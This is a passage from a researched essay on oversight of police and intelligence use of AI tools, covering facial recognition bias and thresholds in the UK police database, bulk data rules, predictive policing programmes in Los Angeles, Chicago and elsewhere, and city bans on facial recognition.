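Noël has also limited how long CSIS can keep data. In 2024 he let it keep a foreign dataset for one year instead of the five it wanted, because CSIS had left out information about a breach involving Canadians' data. CSIS supplied the information and got its renewal in 2025. In another renewal, he observed that CSIS had searched a dataset so rarely in five years that it was hard to argue that keeping it would be useful. Overseers could apply the same test to AI models, since actual use is better evidence of need than a forecast.

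A refused activity can later be approved in another form. In 2024 Noël rejected a set of CSE's supporting activities because they would also have served operations under other authorisations. The next year CSE left them out of that authorisation, and they seem to have reappeared in a different one, which he approved, according to *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a blog about Canadian signals intelligence. The refusal may have achieved what it should, since the approved version limited support to the operations it described. The post raises the possibility that the new activities involved AI, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

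### How Britain relaxed its rules on data for AI

The UK passed its 2024 Act in response to the agencies' complaints that the 2016 rules on bulk personal datasets were too burdensome for publicly available material and held back their work on machine learning, which needs large amounts of data. Under those rules, a minister and a judge had to approve a public dataset in much the same way as a confidential one. Lord Anderson, a barrister who reviewed the proposals in 2023, supported lighter rules.

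The new rules cover datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of the agency, or someone acting for them, can now authorise these datasets without a minister's approval. A judicial commissioner approves either the individual dataset or a whole category. Once a category is approved, the agency can add datasets to it without returning to the commissioner.

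There is a good argument for this, because requiring a minister's signature to keep an archive of news articles does little to protect anyone and takes up time that ministers and judges could spend on more intrusive requests. But the upper limit of "low" matters a great deal. Shortly before the law took effect, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, and IPCO raised concerns about how the agencies had defined them.

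IPCO also disputed a more important point in the government's draft code, which suggested that the intended use of the data, such as building and testing machine learning models, could count when deciding whether people's expectation of privacy was low. IPCO agreed that use was relevant, but said it could also count against that conclusion, depending on what the model was for. The objection is sound, because a person who posts a photograph in public may not mind a stranger seeing it, but may mind a great deal if an agency uses it to train software that finds faces in crowds. A judicial commissioner will still have to be convinced that the limits of any category for such work are appropriate, so the loosened law leaves one real check on training data.

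### What outsiders cannot verify

People without security clearance cannot establish which AI tools the agencies use. When Privacy International tried in 2026, it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. It concluded, plausibly, that UK agencies are likely using AI for tasks such as summarising, translation and profiling. Its other conclusion, that the 2016 Act leaves serious gaps, can be checked against the text of the law, and IPCO's own doubts about auditing support it.

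Outsiders cannot judge individual approvals either. Noël publishes every decision with his reasons, which is more than British judicial commissioners do, but the government first removes almost all the key details. In Britain, the 2024 Act gave information supplied by IPCO, or relating to it, an absolute exemption from freedom of information requests. Leveson says he will still be as open as he can, but the public has no right to the information it would need to check this.

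The public also can't be sure that the overseers see everything, and the whole model depends on this. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and released them only in September 2024, after Leveson objected. Canadian law doesn't entitle Noël to see Cabinet confidences, even when a minister relied on them to reach the decision he is reviewing. Sometimes the agency lacks the information itself. GCHQ lost track of thousands of memory sticks, drives and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data, and IPCO said it still lacked a clear understanding of how many were missing or where they were. GCHQ called this a record-keeping problem and says it has fixed it.

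People whom an agency flags by mistake may never find out, which makes it hard for them to complain. A traveller detained at an airport knows that something happened, but a person whom a model ranks highly, and whose messages an analyst then reads, sees no sign of it. British law requires the commissioner to tell somebody about an error only if it caused significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. Four errors met the definition of a serious error in 2025 and none did in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

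## Whether overseers learn of faults in time

A traveller whom GCHQ wrongly links to terrorism, or a person whose old custody photograph keeps coming up in police searches, depends on somebody else to discover the mistake. Defenders of self-governance think the police will usually discover such mistakes first, because they run the tools and hold the data. Critics often accept this but doubt that the police will tell anyone. If the police don't report a fault, an overseer has to find it independently.

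Overseers have rarely learned of faults in time. The Belgian and French regulators learned from press reports about the systems they acted against. By the time the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited Essex Police, the force had already paused its facial recognition cameras over accuracy and bias. The Home Office had evidence that the Police National Database's face search was biased at least 20 months before the ICO heard of the bias.

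### What the laboratory tested

The Home Office commissioned tests of the search software in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for the version police were using, made by the German company Cognitec.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some were custody-style portraits and others were phone pictures, ordinary snapshots or selfies. Testers mixed the portraits with about 180,000 real custody images, split evenly between men and women who were White, Black or Asian. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. The laboratory also used this method on Corsight's software.

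The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. When the right person was not in the database, the software, set to a match threshold of 0.8, returned a wrong face in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

The figure for White people seems to be based on a single false match, so the widely quoted claim that errors were 100 times more common for some groups is only approximate. The gap is still too large to be due to chance.

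The person at risk is usually someone in the database who becomes a possible suspect because they resemble the person in the crime picture. The two generally belong to the same demographic group, so the laboratory estimated the results if the people in crime pictures had the same ethnic mix as people under arrest. Black and Asian people made up about 18% of arrests but, in this estimate, 56% of the wrong faces ranked first at a threshold of 0.7. The real share may be lower, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the police database does not.

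The police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the laboratory test, so police searches at the same threshold probably return wrong faces more often for every group.

### Why a higher threshold narrowed the gap

Two photographs of the same person usually get a high similarity score, and photographs of two strangers usually get a low one. But this software gave pairs of strangers higher scores if both were Black women than if both were White men. A low threshold lets many of those stranger pairs through. A high enough threshold cuts them all off, while most true matches still score above it. The laboratory's results show the gap closing:

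| Match threshold | True positive rate | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

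Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed about nine in ten of the false positives and lost fewer than two in 100 true matches. At 0.90 the software missed more true matches, and the rate varied by ethnicity. It found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. This bias lets some guilty people escape identification, whereas the bias at lower thresholds puts innocent people under suspicion.

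The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to say which threshold police use. The Home Office's *Summary* of the test reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where the racial gap was wide.

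### When each body learned of the bias

Most of the dates come from two sources. One is *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents from the police chiefs' council. The other is a January 2026 answer by the policing minister, Sarah Jones, reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

- 2022: Home Office tests, a year after an upgrade to the search algorithm, found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.
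- March 2024: the laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings.
- September 2024: police chiefs learned of the bias, and their council ordered a higher threshold.
- October 2024: the council restored the old threshold after forces complained. Home Office ministers learned of the bias the same month.
- April 2025: the laboratory delivered its final report.
- Late November 2025: the ICO learned of the bias.
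- 4 December 2025: the Home Office published the report, on the day it opened its consultation on new rules for facial recognition.
- November 2026: HMICFRS reported on how police use the searches.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to the council's documents.

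Police ran more than 400,000 searches between the draft findings and the day the ICO heard of them. Outside bodies were looking at the same searches during that time. In spring 2025, HMICFRS pressed forces to search more and wanted a rule requiring officers to run a search before closing an investigation, Biometric Update reported. It seems likelier that the inspectorate did not know about the bias than that it knew and recommended more searches regardless. The ICO gave South Wales Police its top rating for retrospective searches in 2025, before it knew of the bias. That force had searched the national database 1,727 times in 2023–24, according to Home Office figures given to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

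Even when the Home Office published the results, its summary did not mention that the threshold had been raised and then restored. The public learned this from journalists a few days later.

### The police defence

Police chiefs defend the decision to restore the threshold on public safety grounds. Their lead on the database told DESIblitz that it "was not taken lightly and was made to best protect the public". An unused lead can leave a rapist free, and the tool is much less useful if it returns a result in one search in seven instead of more than half.

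The strength of this defence depends on how many of the lost results showed the right person. Wilding and Boffey report no figure for that, but the laboratory's results imply very few. In the laboratory, the software kept about 92% of its true matches even at 0.9. If the same were true in police use, and only 14 searches in 100 still returned a face, at most about 15 of the original 56 could have contained the right person. The other 41 or so would have shown only strangers.

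Pictures from real crimes are worse than the laboratory's, however, and a blurred still of the offender may score below a sharp picture of someone else. Some of the results lost at the higher threshold were therefore probably good leads. Police could find out how many by using that threshold to rerun database searches that correctly named the offender in solved cases.

The second defence is that trained people check every result and treat a match as intelligence, not proof. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures do not refute this. But good checks reduce the number of mistakes, not necessarily the disparity between groups. If operators rejected 19 of every 20 false matches in every group, Black women would still wrongly become suspects far more often than White women.

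HMICFRS later found that some officers had relied on matches without enough checking. In the US, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a mistaken match. She was eight months pregnant, and the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. US police forces use different systems, so the number is weak evidence about Britain, but Woodruff's case shows that officers can miss an obvious contradiction.

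According to the police chiefs' documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search as of November 2025. This is weak reassurance, because forces did not always log their searches and an officer who arrests the wrong person may not trace the error to the software. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary how the department tracks such arrests and how many there have been. Liberty had told the committee about men from ethnic minorities who said police had wrongly arrested them after false matches, including one case that came after the laboratory's report.

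The third defence is that the Home Office has bought a better algorithm. Wilding and Boffey reported that it would be in use in 2026, but the Home Office now says it will start in 2027, about three years after the draft findings. Officials say the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". But the old software also had a setting, 0.85, at which the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives. The committee was therefore right to ask whether police must use the fair settings or may choose others.

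### Who could have found it sooner

An auditor would have had good reason to ask about bias and thresholds. By 2023 the laboratory had tested a rival product, NEC's NeoFace, and found no false positives at a high threshold but a significant racial imbalance at lower ones, as ID Tech Wire reported. The US government had also published test results for Cognitec's earlier algorithms, with error rates by demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But the ICO audits one force at a time and concentrates on how the force governs its data. The fault lay in national software that the Home Office had bought, so a good audit of a single force could easily miss it, and an audit of the Home Office would have been more likely to find it.

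A duty to report faults would have been cheaper. Whoever commissions a test of a police AI tool would have to send the results to a regulator within, say, 30 days. British law already requires similar reports for other problems. Police must normally tell the ICO about a serious loss of personal data within 72 hours, and intelligence agencies must report surveillance errors to IPCO. Neither duty covers a biased search, because nobody has lost data or broken the terms of a warrant.

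If such a duty covered only final reports, the ICO would have heard of the laboratory's findings in April 2025, six months after the chiefs had restored the old threshold. If it also covered drafts, the ICO would have heard in March 2024 and could have joined the argument before that decision. But drafts can be wrong, so officials may reasonably want to check them first. A sensible compromise would be to require a report as soon as a finding leads police to change how they use a tool, which here would have been September 2024.

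A force can avoid a duty to report by not testing, so it would have to come with a duty to test. In November 2026 the government promised to require rigorous independent testing for bias, but its announcement mentions no duty to send the results to anyone. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, had told Wilding and Boffey when the scandal broke that the Home Office should consider how to keep regulators informed of research on bias.

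Prior approval would have been the strongest safeguard but the most demanding. If the Home Office had needed an outside body's permission to install the upgraded algorithm in 2021, that body could have insisted on seeing test results first. Police searches of the database rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, according to Liberty Investigates, so a test before the upgrade would have come before most of the searches. If settings had also needed approval, the October 2024 decision on the threshold would have gone to somebody who did not need the leads. The approving body might still have agreed to the lower threshold, but it would have had to explain why.

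Forces may have good reasons to adjust a threshold, such as poor pictures. If a regulator had to approve every adjustment, it would soon have a backlog like San Diego's, and forces would have to wait. There would be few requests if forces needed approval only to go below a threshold that an independent test had found fair.

Local hearings would probably have done the least to reveal the fault. No council or elected commissioner buys the national database, and the American ordinances require a new vote when police use a tool for a new purpose, not when they lower its threshold. An annual report might have revealed the change if somebody had known to ask about it. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) called the fault a "concerning in-built bias", but only after the Home Office had published the report on it.

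With duties to test the system and report any change in its use, an outsider would therefore have learned of the problem about 14 months earlier, at little cost. Prior approval might have prevented the problem, but only if the approving body had the skill and staff to interpret the test results.

### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could test whether a reporting law helps regulators learn of faults sooner by comparing delays for faults found before and after it. For each known fault, they would measure the time from the first written finding inside the police or government to the day a regulator learned of it. By that measure, the delay for the database was three to four years, because the Home Office's own tests found differences in 2022. It was 20 months if counted only from the laboratory's draft findings. In Essex the delay was perhaps three months, from the Cambridge results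 to the arrival of the ICO's auditors. Two cases are too few for a baseline, but documents exist for others.

Police might respond to the law by commissioning fewer tests, so a shorter delay alone would not show that the law worked. Researchers would also need to count the tests each year and estimate how many faults go unreported. A regulator could make that estimate by testing a few randomly chosen police tools itself. If those tests kept finding faults that forces had not reported, the reporting duty would be failing and money would be better spent on auditors. If they found almost none, the defenders of self-governance would have a much stronger case.

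Comparing Scotland and Northern Ireland, which the planned law would not cover, with the rest of the UK would be harder. Their forces also use the national database, and a report on a shared system reaches everyone at once. A difference could appear only in tools that forces buy for themselves.

Whether overseers learn of faults in time also depends on what regulators do with the information. In December 2025 the ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" and said it was considering its next steps. Eleven months later, HMICFRS found that the bias was still there.

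## What ended predictive policing programmes

Police kept using the national face search after learning it was biased, because it produced leads. They have been more willing to give up predictive policing. Los Angeles, Chicago, Santa Cruz in California and Pasco County in Florida have all ended programmes. Campaigners usually credit audits, bans and lawsuits, but how much credit overseers deserve depends partly on how well the tools worked, because a force has little reason to defend a tool that doesn't help it.

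### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence for place-based forecasting comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler, Short and colleagues tested an algorithm there against the department's own crime analysts (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015).

For each 150-metre square on the map, the algorithm estimates the current rate of crime:

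λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the square's usual crime rate over the past year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each recent crime there, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the boost fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquake aftershocks.

Every day the algorithm and an analyst each predicted which squares would have the most crime, usually picking 20 for each 12-hour shift. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds, and were to spend their spare time on shift in the marked squares. The trial lasted 510 days across the three divisions and covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

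| | Algorithm's squares | Analysts' squares |
|---|---|---|
| Target crimes that fell inside the squares | 81 of 1,938 (4.2%) | 44 of 2,015 (2.2%) |
| Estimated change in daily crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares | −0.98 | −0.47 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The algorithm's forecasts were clearly better. They also beat an analyst's in Kent, England, where police did not act on either set of forecasts. But the software sold because of an estimated 7.4% fall in crime at average patrol levels, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58.

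That result is much weaker than the forecasting one. The two estimated effects differ by 0.51, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.67), so the algorithm's advantage over the analysts could easily be chance. The experiment also randomised which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers have less spare time on days with many calls, so high crime would coincide with little patrol in the squares even if the patrols had no effect. Defenders can answer that this pattern should then have been just as strong on the analysts' days, but it was only about half as strong.

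Comparing the days themselves avoids the problem and nearly eliminates the difference. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The trial did not demonstrate a gain, though a real gain of a few per cent would be hard to detect in so few days.

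Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, and three more sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the company ties, and randomising the maps guards against some kinds of bias, but every author was connected to either the seller or the buyers.

### Tests by people without a stake

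Researchers at RAND, a non-profit institute, ran a similar experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, studied a programme that gave police monthly maps of small areas at higher risk of property crime. The maps drew on records including past property crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder, and special operations units concentrated on the marked areas. The districts followed the prediction model as planned, but the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell. An experiment on a handful of districts can miss a small effect, but it would probably have found a large one.

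In 2013 Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of people whom a model rated most likely to commit or suffer gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the pilot list with similar people who were not on it. According to mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, probably because detectives looked through the list for suspects.

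Journalists ran a simpler check on PredPol's product in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 forecasts were right, a rate of under 0.5%, even though a forecast counted as right if the crime happened at any time in a shift of more than 11 hours. For burglary the rate was 0.1%. The analysis left out 129 squares that officers had visited. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if an officer goes to a square and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officer scared the offender away.

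Plainfield's 0.5% is the share of marked squares that had a crime, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.2% in Los Angeles, which is the share of crimes that fell inside marked squares. On its days in the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm marked about 8,700 squares, and 81 crimes fell inside them. By Plainfield's measure, the forecasts in the algorithm's best-known success were right less than 1% of the time. A burglary on any one block in any one shift is rare, so even a good forecast will usually be wrong.

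The software issued about 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, where people never reported more than 22 crimes in a day, so it had little chance of a high hit rate. A better test would be whether the forecasts beat an analyst's guesses, which can't be judged from the hit rate alone. In practice, though, an officer would have had to visit more than 200 squares to be in the right one once.

### How arrest data can send patrols back

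A wrong forecast can also produce records that seem to confirm it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 21 offences in district A and 20 in district B. The force has one spare patrol, which it sends each day to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one offence a day wherever it goes. It goes to A on the first day, which raises A's total to 22, so it goes to A again. After 30 days, A has 51 recorded offences and B still has 20. The software seems to have picked the right district, but the patrol never went to B, where it would have found just as many offences.

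If residents of each district also report two offences a day, the totals after 30 days are 111 for A and 80 for the other district. A's share of recorded crime is 58% instead of 72%, but the patrol still goes to A every day. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves with a mathematical model that, in general, reports from the public weaken the loop but can't remove it.

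They also showed that police can prevent the loop by changing the data they feed into the software, without altering the software. One way is to give an offence less weight the more heavily police patrolled the place where they found it. If district A gets 75 patrols out of 100 and district B gets 25, police will find 75 offences in A and 25 in B. Dividing each number by the district's share of patrols gives 100 for both, which is correct.

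Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland. It marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), and new arrests there would go back into the data. In response, PredPol's chief executive told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company never used arrest data or forecast drug crime, and that it forecast only crimes with a clear victim, such as car theft and robbery.

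That is a good reply to the drug example, since the owner of a stolen car usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but it is weaker for crimes that many victims don't report. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) cites a second study of the Los Angeles trial, which found no significant difference in the proportion of minority people arrested when police used the algorithm. PredPol's founders co-wrote that study, and it compared the algorithm with analysts, whose own maps may have had the same bias.

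The feedback loop was much tighter in the LAPD's person-based programme, Operation LASER, which gave people points for their records. More points brought more police attention, and so more stops, which could add more points. Arrests and gang membership added five points each, and each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one. A sergeant told the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent months with the department, that officers might stop a man for jaywalking one day and for not signalling a turn the next, and "that's two points", according to The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021).

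Department staff told the inspector general that a contact counted only if a gun was involved, which would have weakened the feedback loop. But this was not a written rule, and several people had 20 to 45 contacts on record, with 45 contacts worth as many points as nine arrests for violent crime.

### Why Los Angeles dropped LASER

The LAPD started LASER in one area in 2011 and had extended it to 16 of its 21 areas by 2018. Analysts drew zones around clusters of gun crime, and each area kept a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders". Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car. Deputy Chief Kato defended the bulletin to the radio station KMUW (2018), saying that it helped focus on the small share of people who commit most crime and that officers still needed a lawful reason to stop anyone.

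The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The inspector general works for the Police Commission, the civilian panel that oversees the department. The commission held a public meeting in July and ordered the review in August.

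The review, published in March 2019, found that five of the eight areas its staff visited had picked people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violence, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. Officers could not find the person in about 70% of their attempts to check on or contact people. The active list was 53% Latino and 31% Black, close to the make-up of people arrested for violent crime in the city, although those arrests also depend on where police look.

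The zones showed little benefit. In 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside them and by 4% elsewhere in the same areas. Up to a third of the patrol time the department recorded in the zones came from cars parked at police buildings inside them.

The inspector general made 12 recommendations, including written rules, a right of appeal for people on the list and regular public reporting, but did not recommend closing LASER. *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that commissioners questioned the programmes at a meeting on 9 April 2019, with protesters present, and that Chief Michel Moore and other LAPD leaders decided to end LASER the next day.

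Poor results alone are unlikely to explain the decision, because Moore told the commission that data-driven programmes had brought the lowest crime rates in years. Running out of money may have played a part, since two federal grants worth $899,959 had paid for most of LASER and the department had spent all but about $400 of them by September 2018. But police could have kept drawing up zones and lists cheaply, because they were already paying about $1.8 million a year for the Palantir data platform that tracked them.

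The audit best explains the department's decision to end LASER. Its spokesman said it was ending the programme because the data were "inconsistent", which was the audit's main finding. Police had been using the tool and their chief defended it, but they gave it up within a month of an outside report. However, the department had stopped issuing the lists of chronic offenders in August 2018, after the public meeting but before the inspector general had found anything, though the public did not learn of this until the following March. Campaigners' pressure and the commission's hearing, rather than the audit, therefore ended the part of LASER that named people.

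### PredPol and the price of a free tool

The LAPD kept using PredPol for another year. In an April 2020 memo, Chief Michel Moore ended its use immediately, citing the city's finances during the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts, according to BuzzFeed News. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said organising had ended it. In October 2019, 450 academics had signed a letter opposing the programme.

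The inspector general's review helps to judge between these accounts because it records that PredPol was free to the department in 2019. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The price had gone up just as the budget fell, so his explanation is plausible.

PredPol was among the first things the Los Angeles Police Department cut. The 2015 trial had estimated that using the algorithm across the city would save society about $17 million a year, compared with no patrols in the squares where it predicted crime. A police chief who believed that estimate would have kept paying. But after eight years the department could not show that PredPol worked. Its two systems for counting patrol time in the squares disagreed, with one recording 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area in 2018 and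 the other 901.

Officers also no longer used the tool as the researchers had tested it. The average stop in a square lasted 20 minutes in the trial, but in January 2019 more than half of the visits lasted 30 seconds or less, so officers were mostly driving through. The real change was smaller, because the trial used officers' own logs and the later count used vehicle tracking, which picks up every passing car. The review asked the LAPD only to sort out its data and keep police buildings out of the squares, not to drop PredPol. It probably mattered mainly because it left the department without a good argument for paying for the tool.

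Plainfield's programme ended because of its cost and officers' lack of interest, with no overseer involved. The city paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, and Captain David Guarino told The Markup that officers hardly used the software, "if at all". Kent Police, which had taken part in the original tests, dropped PredPol in 2018 after five years because the force could not show that the forecasts had reduced crime.

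### Chicago, Santa Cruz and Pasco County

Chicago's list began with 426 people in the pilot, and later versions scored nearly 400,000. The police stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019, before the city's inspector general criticised them as unreliable in January 2020. Officers had not been properly trained to use the scores, controls on who could see them inside and outside the force were too weak, and arrests that never led to a conviction could count against a person.

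The inspector general's published report therefore can't have ended Chicago's programme, but the inquiry behind it may have helped, because a force that expects criticism has a reason to act first. Other causes had been building for longer. RAND had found no benefit in 2016, the press had been hostile for years, and the federal grants that paid for the work were temporary. Chicago's inspector general probably deserves less credit than the one in Los Angeles, where the chief was still defending the programmes when the commission met.

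Police in Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, were among the company's first customers in 2011. Andy Mills suspended use of the software in 2017, the year he became police chief. In June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, making Santa Cruz the first American city to do so. The software was already out of use, but the ban meant that a new chief could no longer bring it back on their own authority. Police could still use other kinds of data tool, such as licence plate readers.

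The Pasco County sheriff's office ran a harsher programme from 2011. It scored residents on their criminal records, counting arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges, and sent deputies to the homes of those with the highest scores, often repeatedly. The Tampa Bay Times exposed the programme in September 2020. One former deputy described the aim as making people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

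Four residents sued in March 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024, after telling the court that the programme was over. It paid $105,000 and admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights. The newspaper's report started the process, but the sheriff defended the programme after the report and gave it up only during the lawsuit. He is an elected official with no police commission above him, so a court was the obvious place to challenge him. The admission also makes reviving the programme risky, because the next plaintiff could rely on it.

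### What came back

Some policing practices continued after the programmes that used them ended. In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the LAPD launched Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. Hackman, Medina and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department*, describe the approach as a way to build trust and tell officers to use community engagement more than enforcement. The guidebook also lists "location-based enforcement" among the approach's main components and keeps the crime analysis centres that had helped to run LASER. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, written by critics of the LAPD, calls the approach LASER renamed and reorganised.

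The critics are partly right, because police kept the idea of sending patrols to small areas that the data picked out. According to MyNewsLA, Moore's April 2019 memo on LASER proposed looking for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, which is the size of a PredPol square. The guidebook's stated goals don't restore the points or the bulletins naming chronic offenders. On the scale of constraint used for other tools, Los Angeles permanently ended its person-based list but only changed practice on places.

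PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers, bought some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction code. It had little need for that code because it had bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Forecasting has become one feature among many in software that also tracks patrols. A ban on "PredPol" by name would cover no current product, so an ordinance has to describe what the software does.

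Some uses of the same data do not involve patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers from Rutgers University found that many assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Sending builders to these places can't create the feedback loop that sending patrols does, because builders don't add arrests to the data.

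### Europe in 2025 and 2026

European police have moved the other way. In 2017 the Netherlands became the first country to adopt place-based forecasting nationwide, with its Crime Anticipation System, although an evaluation of the pilots had found no clear effect on crime. Weak results therefore can't fully explain why American forces gave up their systems. Price probably explains some of the difference, because the Dutch police built their system themselves and had no vendor who could raise the price.

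In February 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used predictive policing. Most of these had used tools that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used software that scores individuals. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the tools repeat the racial bias in police records. Its count included forces that had since stopped, so it is a better measure of how widely the tools spread than of current use.

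London's Metropolitan Police also replaced a challenged tool with a similar one. It went on using its Gangs Matrix after the Information Commissioner's Office ordered it to fix the database in 2018. In November 2022, to settle Liberty's lawsuit, the Met accepted that the way it ran the database was unlawful. It closed the matrix in February 2024 and introduced the Violence Harm Assessment, which also ranks people by the harm they are thought likely to cause. The regulator's order and the lawsuit changed who could be listed and on what evidence.

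The government is also building new systems. In April 2025 Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, to predict which people with a criminal record might go on to kill. Officials said it was for research only. Statewatch objected that the data, from Greater Manchester Police and other bodies, covered hundreds of thousands of people, some with no conviction. In August 2025 ministers announced a national crime map that would use AI to forecast where violence, theft and antisocial behaviour were likely, with initial funding of £4 million and a target date of 2030.

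Overseers in Britain will have few ways to stop police forecasting tools. The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone does not apply in Britain, and even if it did, it would not cover tools that map where crime is likely. Ethics committees, such as the one that reviews West Midlands Police's risk models, can only advise. The watchdog that the Home Office promised in November 2026 is for biometrics, so forecasting tools would fall outside its remit unless Parliament added them. That leaves mainly the ICO. After it issued an order to the Met in 2018, it took more than five years and a lawsuit to close one database.

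## Whether limits on facial recognition hold after they are adopted

Some American cities have forbidden their police to use facial recognition at all. San Francisco became the first major city to do so in May 2019. Five years later, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for a ban, according to a trade association's count that MacMillan (2024) cited in the Washington Post.

A ban on facial recognition should be the easiest limit to check, because a single search violates it. But someone has to find out about the search, and the next council or legislature has to keep the ban in place.

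### What the bans cover

San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments to obtain or use facial recognition, or any information that comes from it. It does not apply to private businesses or federal agencies. Police may keep a result they receive by accident, provided they did not ask for it and they log it. The city's elected Board of Supervisors soon had to add an exemption for city employees whose phones unlocked by recognising a face.

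Boston's June 2020 ban also stops officials from having someone else run the software. Boston police may still use evidence from a face search to investigate a specific crime if no city official requested the search. That September, Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances restricting facial recognition, one for city departments and one for private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Anyone harmed when a business breaks the rules can sue it for at least $1,000 for each day of the violation.

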